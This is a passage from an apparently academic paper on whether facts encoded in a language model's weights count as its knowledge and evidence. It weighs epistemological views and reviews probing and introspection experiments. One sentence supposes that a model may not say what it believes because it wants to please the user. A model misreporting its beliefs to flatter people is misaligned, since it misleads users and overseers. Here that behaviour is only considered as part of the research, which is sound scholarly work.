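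In one of Silva's examples, Silva knows that North Rhine-Westphalia is Germany's most populous state and that Germany has no more than 85 million residents. Silva sees that the state must therefore have no more than 85 million, but has not yet formed that belief. Even at this moment, Silva is hardly ignorant of the conclusion. One might reply that Silva is in a position to know it. But suppose psychologists always interrupt at this moment with a convincing lie that the original evidence was fabricated. Silva would then never come to know the conclusion, but for an instant would still seem to have it as a reason. The example is persuasive only if one agrees that seeing what follows from one's knowledge is enough to have the conclusion as a reason.

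Silva's account is more favourable to latent facts because the main doubt in case A is whether the model believes the truth. Weights that store a fact learned from good sources might represent it non-accidentally, even if the model asserts something else. One version of the account, though, requires that the agent could not easily have had a false representation by the same method. Learning from good sources may meet this condition, but answering a reverse question without thinking does not, so the result depends on which of these counts as the method.

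There is a further obstacle if the network stores the reverse fact separately or not at all. Silva allows that people can represent a consequence of their beliefs indirectly, but claims this only for people who are consciously considering both the beliefs and the fact that the consequence follows. Nothing suggests that the model does anything similar when it answers immediately. Even if the model is in a position to be aware of the fact, it may not possess it, because Silva treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient for possession.

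### Being able to use a fact as a reason

Johnny is aware of his memory of the geography teacher, but he can't use it as a reason to believe that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland. Errol Lord's account explains what Johnny lacks. Way reports in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?* that, for Lord, someone possesses a reason for a response if they are in a position to manifest knowledge about how to use it for that response. Lord's earlier version (2013) combined being in a position to know the reason with having a certain disposition. In *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know*, Schroeder (2019) credits Lord with the first clear and explicit account of this practical side of possession.

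Lord argues that what we ought to do depends only on reasons that could guide us. Suppose flipping a light switch will electrocute your neighbour through an unforeseeable series of coincidences. You couldn't leave the switch alone for that reason, so you couldn't deserve credit for leaving it alone. Lord concludes that the danger doesn't determine what you ought to do.

Way objects with the example of a doctor who knows that one drug would cure her patient and another would only relieve the pain. She can give only one, and although she has no way of knowing it, she is unable to give the cure. Way thinks she ought to give the painkiller but couldn't deserve full credit for doing so, because as far as she can tell she would be letting the patient die. This weakens Lord's argument about what we ought to do, but it doesn't show that anyone can possess a fact they can't use. Way also grants, for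 the sake of argument, that acting on a fact requires possessing it.

Schroeder raises a more direct problem for Lord's account of possession. Bernie reasonably believes that his glass contains gin and tonic, but it contains petrol. Someone exactly like him, with the same history and surroundings, has a glass of real gin and tonic. Only the second person can know what is in the glass, so on Lord's view the two possess different reasons. Lord replies that both know how the drink looks, and that this is usually an equally good reason for both. But the fact that a drink looks like gin and tonic is a much weaker reason to take a sip than the fact that it is gin and tonic. Lord accepts that different actions may be rational for some people who differ this little.

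On Lord's view, the model in case A possesses the fact about Oasis as a reason for its answer when it names the club, because it can use the fact to give that answer, but not when it names the band, because it can't use the fact that way without thinking first. If the model may think first, whether it possesses the fact as a reason for naming the band depends on whether it is already in a position to use a fact it still has to retrieve. A fact that only a probe can find gives the model no reason for any answer.

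### Having a fact for a task

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that describing what people believe isn't enough to explain what they do. In their example, Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is his neighbour in 23-H. If he simply believes that Ogden lives there, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Similarly, a phone book sorted by name contains the same listings as one sorted by number, but only the second lets a reader quickly find whose number they have.

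Elga and Rayo suggest saying what information an agent has relative to a condition, such as a particular question or task. They set this out in an access table. For the Oasis example, assuming that the model finds the right band by thinking, the table might look like this:

| Condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| Direct question: where did Oasis play its first gig? | Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk |
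| Reverse question, without thinking: which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Another band did |
| The same reverse question, with thinking | Oasis did |
| Source context: a passage about Oasis that stops just before the club's name | Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk |

The second row contains a falsehood, which Elga and Rayo allow because they don't require information to be true. In this respect the model is less like Jack than like the witness in another of their examples, who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat man with no beard. It would be wrong to call the witness uncertain, because an uncertain witness would hesitate. Saying only that the witness has both beliefs wouldn't distinguish this person from someone who helps draw a beard but picks out clean-shaven men.

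On this account, the model has access to the truth about Oasis when answering the direct question, but not when immediately answering the reverse question. This explains the pattern in case A better than a single yes or no, and researchers can test each row. It also doesn't require deciding whether the weights store one fact or two, because access tables are neutral about how a mind or machine works. But a fact that a probe can find and no prompt can elicit appears in no row, even though a mentalist might count it as evidence.

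The main difficulty is deciding how many rows to include. A table with a row for every wording would merely list the model's responses, while one with too few rows would miss real differences. Elga and Rayo recommend balancing accuracy against simplicity. For language models, the experiments by Calderon and colleagues suggest using separate rows for direct and reverse questions, but not for different wordings of the same question.

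Elga and Rayo also give an example that resembles case B. To turn a bicycle right, a rider typically begins by steering left. Competent cyclists do this, but most say the opposite when they explain how to turn. The information is available to them for riding but not for explaining. Similarly, a model might have the result of one of its paths available for adding 36 and 59 but not for describing how it reached 95.

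Others have connected information with evidence, though information isn't necessarily evidence. Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* uses fragmentation to explain how a fact that a scientist already knows can support a new theory. Schwarz discusses a chess player who misses an easy checkmate, describes the problem as "one of access, not ignorance", and thinks fragmentation models look promising.

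### When one verdict is needed

A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's immediate answers can look at the relevant row of its table. Judging whether a particular recommendation was rational is harder, because different rows may support different actions. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give each row its own probabilities and propose that agents should use those in the row for their present condition to maximize expected value.

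In the example of the interacting drugs, recommending drug A has a value of 7.8 using the row for immediate answers and −56 using the row for answers after thinking. Under the rule, the model should recommend the drug when it answers immediately and withhold it when it answers after thinking.

Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an option with its own expected value, so the model may still have been wrong to answer immediately. In their example, someone offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at once. He works through it piece by piece, discovers that it must be false and declines the bet.

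Suppose the model's row for immediate answers gives the interaction a probability of 3%, and thinking would certainly reveal any interaction. Thinking would avoid an expected loss of 56 in 3% of cases, so it is worth 0.03 × 56 = 1.68. If the loss from the delay is smaller than that, the model should think first. If thinking revealed only half of such interactions, it would still be worth 0.84. We can therefore use the rule to criticize the immediate recommendation without counting the interaction as evidence the model already had.

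However, judging each action by a single row gives up the idea that an agent should respond to all its evidence together. Suppose each of the two facts in Williamson's random-number example is available in a different row. The rule then approves of betting on an odd number in both conditions, although the two facts together rule out an odd number.

Thinking can unify the table's rows, but in a language model the effect may not last. In Elga and Rayo's model of reasoning, logical information found in one condition becomes available in all the others. They assume perfect memory for simplicity. A language model can use what it writes while thinking in the rest of its answer, but this doesn't change its weights. The next conversation normally begins with the original table, so a model might withhold drug A in one conversation and recommend it in the next, and both choices could satisfy Elga and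 Rayo's rule.

One might reach an overall verdict by counting a fact as evidence if it appears in any row of the table. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding principle for belief, and prefer to ask whether the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour we expect from someone with that belief. Another possibility, which Beddor takes from James Joyce, is that people possess evidence to different degrees. A model might then possess the fact about the drug interaction to a greater degree the more readily it can retrieve it. But this wouldn't tell us whether to value the recommendation at 7.8, −56 or something in between.

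## Whether a network knows the facts its weights encode

On E=K, whether the model's evidence supports recommending drug A depends on whether the model knows that the two drugs interact. Researchers often say that a model "knows" a fact when it passes a test, such as answering four questions about the fact correctly, but this may not be enough for knowledge in Williamson's sense. Philosophers also disagree about what knowledge requires, and latent facts qualify much more easily under some of their standards than under others.

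### Standards of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues take definitions of knowledge from epistemology and work out how they might apply to language models. The simplest defines knowledge as true belief. This doesn't count every lucky guess as knowledge, because people often don't believe their own guesses. A defender of this definition can also require a belief to fit with the thinker's other beliefs. A model that says Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but denies that Oasis ever played in a club called the Boardwalk, wouldn't meet this requirement.

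Another definition of knowledge adds justification to true belief. This excludes some lucky true beliefs but not all of them, since someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock can have a justified true belief without knowing the time. The definition is also hard to combine with E=K. If all justification came from evidence, and all evidence was knowledge, a model would have to know something before it could come to know anything. Some knowledge would therefore need another source of justification, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. If justification requires access on reflection, as BonJour thought, then so does knowledge. A latent fact would then count as evidence under E=K only if the model had access to what justified it, and externalists and access internalists would have much less to disagree about.

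Williamson treats knowledge as basic rather than as belief that meets further conditions, so his view gives no list of conditions to check in a network. We can ask whether the network remembers the fact, but on his view knowledge still entails belief, so a network can't know anything unless it has beliefs.

In virtue theories, knowledge is true belief that a thinker reaches through an intellectual virtue, such as a good memory or careful reasoning. Some versions also require the thinker to care about the truth, which would be hard to establish for a network. Under a more practical standard, a true belief is knowledge if it helps the thinker make correct predictions. This standard suits language models well because they are initially trained to predict text.

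Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can know things. The survey records opinion in 2024, when models were much weaker. Even a large majority for one definition wouldn't show whether E=K should use it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's 2026 account of machine knowledge starts from possessing information and being able to use it to guide action. Earlier, Ilker Yildirim and Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", and possibly the kind of knowledge of the world that humans have. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that this proposal treats language models as agents when they are only models. Similarly, a computer weather model contains a great deal of information about storms that forecasters use, but the model itself doesn't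 seem to know anything. If this objection is right, then on E=K a network's evidence includes neither its latent facts nor the facts it reports correctly.

Tacit knowledge is a less demanding option. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire it, using Martin Davies's definition. Roughly, a speaker tacitly knows a grammatical rule if a single internal state helps to explain all the judgements that depend on the rule, even if the speaker can't put the rule into words. To tacitly know the truth about Oasis, a model would presumably need one stored state that explains its answers about both the club and the band. The experiments by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry suggest that a model may store a fact separately from its reverse. If so, it might tacitly know how to get from the band to the club without tacitly knowing the single truth that answers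 both questions.

### Whether a model believes anything

Most of these standards require belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes an easy argument that language models have beliefs: they know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a special kind of belief. This argument can't settle what a model knows, since it assumes that models know things. But the paper also identifies a distinctive feature of belief, that a belief is defective if it isn't true. A network's internal states might instead have the function of predicting text, in which case a state that correctly predicted a false sentence in a novel would not be defective.

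The training that follows a model's initial stage may provide an answer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences selects internal states partly because they contribute to factually accurate answers. Those states would then have the function of representing the world, and would be defective when they misrepresented it.

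Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of belief into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act on them. They think the case for representations is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the network was using the information, and the probe was not merely computing the position itself.

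Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the common objection that a language model only predicts words. They argue that representing the world can be a good way to predict what people will write about it. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about humans, who were shaped partly by a process that favours reproduction yet track the truth in some areas.

The case for dispositions to act is weaker. According to interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever happens inside it. Programs that use language models to write software seem to fit this description, since they break a goal into smaller ones, test their code and try again when it fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and each session normally starts without memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small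 change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They conclude that the question remains open.

Case A shows this instability. In reply, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a model produces a different agent, with its own beliefs. The agent that answers immediately might then not believe that the band was Oasis, while another agent with the same weights thinks first and comes to believe it. Alternatively, they suggest that a model may have stable beliefs but not always say what it believes, perhaps because it wants to please the user. A wish to please might explain flattery, but it is hard to see how it would explain naming the wrong band.

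*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think the problem is smaller in better models. The study inferred a model's underlying belief about an event from many of its responses, then checked how much of that belief a single question could reveal. In the best models, asking once for a probability captured over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide, and the inferred beliefs were less coherently related to what the models did. This does not resolve case A, because a model could have coherent beliefs about most things and still give conflicting answers about Oasis.

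### Stored beliefs in fixed weights

In their article, Goldstein and Levinstein draw most of their evidence for representations from activations, but a latent fact is stored in the weights. They distinguish occurrent representations, which appear in the activations when the model processes a prompt, from dispositional ones, which the weights store. This parallels the difference between a belief someone is thinking about and one they have merely stored.

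The distinction matters because of an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton:

1. Someone has a belief only if they ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it.
2. People ought to do only what they are able to do.
3. So someone has a belief only if they are able to change it in response to such evidence.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from its context, so its occurrent representations can change during a conversation. But they allow that Helton's argument might leave models with occurrent beliefs and no dispositional ones. When the model gives the wrong name, it represents the truth about Oasis only dispositionally. If that representation isn't a belief, the model doesn't know the truth, and E=K excludes it from the model's evidence until the model retrieves it by thinking, just as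 the strict reading of access does.

Fixed weights don't by themselves seem to prevent a language model from having stored beliefs. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to store anything new but still believe that Paris is the capital of France. If we gave this person convincing evidence that the capital had moved, they could accept it for the rest of the conversation and then forget it. A language model can similarly accept new evidence during a conversation without retaining it afterward. The comparison depends on temporary revision being enough for the person to count as still having the old belief.

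*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how models revise their answers after being given the same belief in different ways, such as through a list of outcomes or a summary of them. For an ideal observer, the amount of evidence behind a belief should determine how far new evidence shifts it. In models with 8 to 12 billion weights, a summary had as much influence as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. In models with 27 to 32 billion weights, a summary of 64 observations could count for up to five times as much as the full record. Larger models were no closer to the ideal. Two states that produce the same answer can therefore respond very differently to new evidence, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. But people also weigh evidence badly, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

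### When a representation is a belief

A probe might find the truth about Oasis in a model's activations even if the model doesn't believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should usually be right about things we expect the model to have true beliefs about.
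- Coherence: it should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change it.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to identify a model's beliefs accurately, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanied truth in the original sentences. Networks also may not represent truth uniformly, since Marks and Tegmark found that they seem to represent it somewhat differently in ordinary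 statements about cities than in negated ones.

Facts that only a probe can find do poorly on these requirements. The probes that Gekhman and colleagues trained ranked answers fairly well, but the study used only one phrasing of each question, so we don't know whether the rankings would survive rewording. A bigger problem is that the model may not use these facts. If it never names a book's author in 1,000 attempts at the question, it doesn't seem to rely on the author's identity when it answers.

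The model might still use the information about the author's identity for something else, such as describing the book's style. Millière and Buckner explain how researchers can test for use by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. If editing what the probe reads as the author's identity changed how the model described the book, this would be evidence that the model used the information. Whether that use was enough for belief would depend on how widely it extended. An effect on one description would be much narrower than the varied role that beliefs play in people.

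The intermediate results in case B have the opposite profile. When the model adds 36 and 59, the result that the last digit is 5 appears to help produce the answer, so it does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement. But a state that represents only the last digits of sums is very different from a general representation of what is true. By their requirements it is probably not very belief-like, and under E=K it would then not be part of the model's evidence.

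### Four facts, seven standards

This comparison of the standards uses one fact from each grade and assumes that the model has stored all four and isn't guessing. The model can recall the truth about Oasis by thinking. It can complete a novelist's name only after being given the first token, and can name Bobby Paterson as Love and Money's bassist only when given the original passage. The fourth fact is the author of a book, whom a probe ranks first but the model never names. The verdicts below follow from the standards' conditions, and nobody has defended them as a set.

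| Standard | Oasis (thinking) | Novelist (cue) | Paterson (passage) | Author (probe only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Justified true belief | If recall by thinking is reliable | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Knowledge as basic | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Intellectual virtue | If the model's own abilities explain its success | Partly | Partly | No |
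| Useful prediction | Yes, if believed | Perhaps | Perhaps | Only if it helps with other predictions |
| Able to guide action | Yes, given time to think | Only with help | Only with help | No |
| Storage alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There is a good case that the model knows the truth about Oasis, because it needs no outside help to reach it. We often say that people knew something all along if they give a wrong answer and correct themselves a moment later. As Millière and Buckner note, a failure doesn't always show that a system lacks the underlying ability. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking is particularly helpful for reverse questions like this one. The main reason for doubt is that the model confidently names another band, which suggests that it believes something incompatible with the truth. But people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, so this doesn't prove that the model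 lacks the true belief.

The novelist is a harder case. We usually say that people with a name on the tip of their tongue know the name, but they can also tell that they haven't found it yet and often reject wrong suggestions, whereas the model gives a wrong name. On a virtue theory, some of the credit for the eventual answer belongs to whoever supplied the cue. The same is true of Bobby Paterson, although predicting a missing name in a passage is exactly the sort of task that counts under the useful-prediction standard. But if the model doesn't believe the fact until it sees the passage, its success doesn't show that it knew the fact beforehand.

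Storage is the only criterion by which the model clearly knows who wrote the book. Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, which raised accuracy by an average of 12% in relative terms. This doesn't help when the author's name never appears among the samples. If someone supplied the right name as a candidate, the model and probe together might be able to use the stored information. That would be a reason to credit the combined system with knowledge, but not the model on its own.

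### Whether an encyclopedia knows anything

If storing information is enough for knowledge, a printed encyclopedia seems to know where Oasis first played. It contains the information, and people put it there so that others could find it. It also does quite well on several of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, since its sentences are mostly true and mostly agree with each other, and we can read the articles on music and chemistry in the same way. The clearest difference is that the encyclopedia doesn't use the information to do anything.

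Adding a way to look things up doesn't seem to turn stored text into knowledge. A search engine's output depends on the text it stores, but few people would say that it believes what it retrieves. Ned Block's imaginary machine can even hold an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A model can also combine what it has stored with a new question, which makes it a better candidate for knowledge than an encyclopedia. But this advantage depends on the model's ability to use its information, and it can't do much with a fact that only a probe can find.

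A defender of the storage standard could say that storage is enough for knowledge only when the information belongs to an agent. A person's buried memories would then count as knowledge, but an encyclopedia's contents wouldn't, because an encyclopedia isn't an agent. If the model is an agent that knows other things, it could also know who wrote the book. But if a surgeon put a chip containing an encyclopedia in someone's head without connecting it to anything, that person wouldn't seem to know any more than before, even though they are an agent and the information is inside them. If that is right, storage isn't enough even in an agent, and the information must also be connected to the rest of what the agent does.

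A latent fact is arguably unlike the chip, because the model learned it from text in much the same way as the facts it can recall. This is a good reason to treat the fact like a memory, but it doesn't show that the model still knows it, since people can also learn something and later lose the ability to use it.

### When the two views agree

If knowledge requires being able to use information without outside help, E=K counts the truth about Oasis as evidence and excludes the other three facts. Access internalism has the same results on the generous reading, assuming thinking counts as reflection. On this standard, externalism excludes the most deeply buried facts just as internalism does, although it is often presented as the view that allows evidence a thinker can't reach.

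If knowledge requires unaided use, internalists and externalists can agree that a model knows the facts it recalls only with thinking and doesn't know those it encodes but fails to recall even then. If storage is enough for knowledge, they disagree about the second group, which Calderon and colleagues found made up about an eighth of the facts tested for GPT-5 and almost a third for the weaker model Gemma 3 27B. On the strict reading of access, they also disagree about the facts a model recalls only with thinking.

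A more lenient standard could count a model as able to use a fact if it would use it after a cue. E=K would then count the novelist's name as evidence, but access internalism would not. Once someone supplies the cue and the model writes the full name, the name is in its context window and both views can count it. They would still disagree about what evidence the model had before the cue, which is the evidence that matters for an immediate recommendation about drug A.

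Even where the views agree about latent facts, their reasons differ. Both exclude the fact of who wrote the book, E=K because the model can't use the information and access internalism because the model can't become aware of it by reflection. A network might believe something and use it reliably in many tasks but be unable to discover by reflection that it does so. E=K could count the belief as knowledge, and so as evidence, but access internalism could not.

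## Whether a network has anything like reflective access

How often a network has beliefs it can't discover by reflection depends on what it can find out about itself. Researchers have tested this in several ways since 2024, and their results concern two abilities that are easy to confuse. One is retrieving a stored fact, as when a model thinks for a while and then answers "Oasis". The other is detecting one of its own states, which is something like a person noticing that she is guessing.

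### Retrieving a fact and detecting a state

Retrieval gives a model information about the world. It can reach the truth about Oasis by thinking, without learning anything about itself. Self-detection gives it information about itself, such as that its activations represent a certain concept or that a name came from memory. Either can occur without the other. A dog can presumably remember where it buried a bone without noticing that it is remembering. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue can tell she knows it but can't retrieve it.

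If access requires only awareness of the fact, retrieval is enough for access internalism on the generous reading of reflection. It isn't enough on the strict reading, but self-detection might help. If the truth about Oasis were present in the activations and the model could notice it there, the model would be aware of the fact without stating it in the text. On either reading, an internalist who accepts positive access also requires that the model be able to tell that the fact is evidence. For that, the model would need something like the ability to tell that it remembers the fact, which is a form of self-detection.

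*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) contrasts several philosophical accounts of how self-detection works. David Armstrong compared introspection to a sense that scans the mind's own states. Peter Carruthers thinks people infer their own states the same way they infer other people's. According to Alex Byrne, one can answer "do I believe that *p*?" by considering whether *p* is true. Access internalists can accept any of these accounts, since reflection includes reasoning. Byrne's method is the easiest for a language model to follow because it requires only retrieval, but it fails in case A. If asked which band it believed had played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model would consider which band had done so and give the wrong name.

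### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) tested whether a model can know things about itself that another model can't learn from the same examples. They fine-tuned models on questions about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model had to give the second character of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one and compared the two on six data sets that neither had trained on. The models could not think before answering.

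Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point when predicting itself.

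The models also seemed to do more than recall what they had learned about themselves in training. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Training models to predict themselves also improved their estimates of how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" with that probability. On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training one model to predict another reduced it only to 21.3.

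Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. On this hypothesis, a model computes the beginning of its answer and then works out the second character. That would explain why the models couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. If so, the ability is more like retrieval than self-detection. A person can predict what she would say by silently answering the question, without observing anything about how her mind works. Even perfect self-prediction wouldn't reveal the truth in case A, because the model would correctly predict its own answer, which names the wrong band.

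A model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and it might predict itself better for that reason alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, and gave them no training in self-prediction. One experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. The model's probabilities showed which sentence it preferred:

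preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better and measured its preference between the possible replies. If models have privileged access, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point, but they did not. The match depended on how similar two models were, and being the same model added nothing. An experiment on predicting the next word gave no evidence of privileged access either.

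Access internalism doesn't require privileged access, however. Even if your identical twin could predict your opinions as well as you can, you could still discover them by reflection. Another of Song and colleagues' findings is a bigger problem for internalists who want to credit models with access. The models judged grammar well both in their replies to questions and in the probabilities they assigned to sentences, but the two methods agreed only weakly, averaging about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's reply about a sentence was therefore a poor guide to the preference in its probabilities.

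### Access that an outsider lacks

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, offer a strict definition of privileged access for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

- An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover the quantity.
- The model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it.

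An earlier experiment they describe shows why the first condition matters. A model that seemed to know its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, generally reported a high temperature when it had to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model could make the same guess from the text.

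If a model has stored the author of a book but never names the author, the stored information plausibly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is in dispute, because a state can encode information that the rest of the network can't use.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether four open models could control a quantity that an observer couldn't infer from the text. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, received a score after each turn, and was told to maximize it. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the sentiment in the activations was, but nothing in the conversation revealed what was being measured. The models had small and inconsistent effects on their scores. In one set of results, the activations became more positive over time even when the score rewarded negative sentiment or was random. This is only weak evidence against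 self-detection, since people can't always control what they can detect, such as hunger.

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** The model describes its internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
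- **Internality:** This dependence doesn't run through text the model has already produced.
- **Metacognitive representation:** The model represents the fact about its state internally, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

Suppose someone stimulates a model's neurons so that it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The report is accurate, but it fails the last criterion if the model had registered nothing about its state before producing the word.

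Lindsey tested several Claude models against these criteria by injecting concepts into their activations. To get the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report a thought before mentioning the concept and then identify the concept, so it couldn't succeed by reading its own output.

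Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Sometimes a model denied detecting anything but still showed the concept's influence. With "ocean" injected, one reply denied an injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and generally did best, so later models may do better.

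Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports a fifth of the injections and never raises a false alarm. If it reports an injection, there certainly was one. If it reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9), so its silence is weak evidence that there was none. Positive access would require much more, because it allows no misses.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can distinguish its own answers from other words. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the earlier activations, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up an explanation. Injecting the concept after the word had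 appeared didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier states, but tampering with those states can make it accept a word it didn't produce.

### What the injection results show

Singh and colleagues argue that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that an answer came from guessing. They accept that Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition but not that it meets the second. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might detect injections reliably without monitoring anything as a state of its own.

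Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell an injected concept from other anomalies. In some trials they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third choice, manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports could therefore reflect sensitivity to anything unusual.

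Access internalism doesn't require a model to identify where an unusual state came from. A person can notice a headache without knowing whether wine or eye strain caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that identifying the source is different from having a second-order representation, so a model might have or lack one whether or not it passed their test. Their test weakens the claim that models detect interventions specifically, but it doesn't show that models can't detect their own states.

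Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, defend a more favourable reading by examining how models produce these reports. They listed ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or none, and asked the model for the position. The first token of the reply had to give the answer. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3 4B located 54% of the injections, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. Choosing a position at random would locate 10%. But Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general. Llama also reported an injection in more than a third of the trials that had none.

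Random patterns of the same size did not work as well, which suggests that the models were not detecting every disturbance. None of the models located more than 7% of the random patterns, and they reported them about as often as they raised false alarms. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' results, because a model could detect meaningful concepts that don't fit the context, but not random noise, and still be unable to tell whether a concept came from the prompt or an injection.

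Zou and colleagues then studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports an injection, while one or two "router" heads help determine which position it names. The researchers gave the gate heads values from an injection at one position and the router heads values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5%. When the gate heads had the values they would have had without an injection, the models reported a position far less often, even if the router heads still carried the location.

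Information about an injection can therefore be present inside a model without appearing in its answer. Zou and colleagues think this supports a "functional metacognitive interpretation", on which the network processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to report it. The finding is good evidence against a direct mapping from the disturbance to the answer, but weaker evidence of second-order computation. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that detects an open window and another that controls the siren, but it doesn't seem to represent its own states.

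Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a feature that responds to several kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence for the first property. In models trained to report low-level internal signals, the components that detect anomalies also helped to report signals that arose naturally.

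### Telling memory from guesswork

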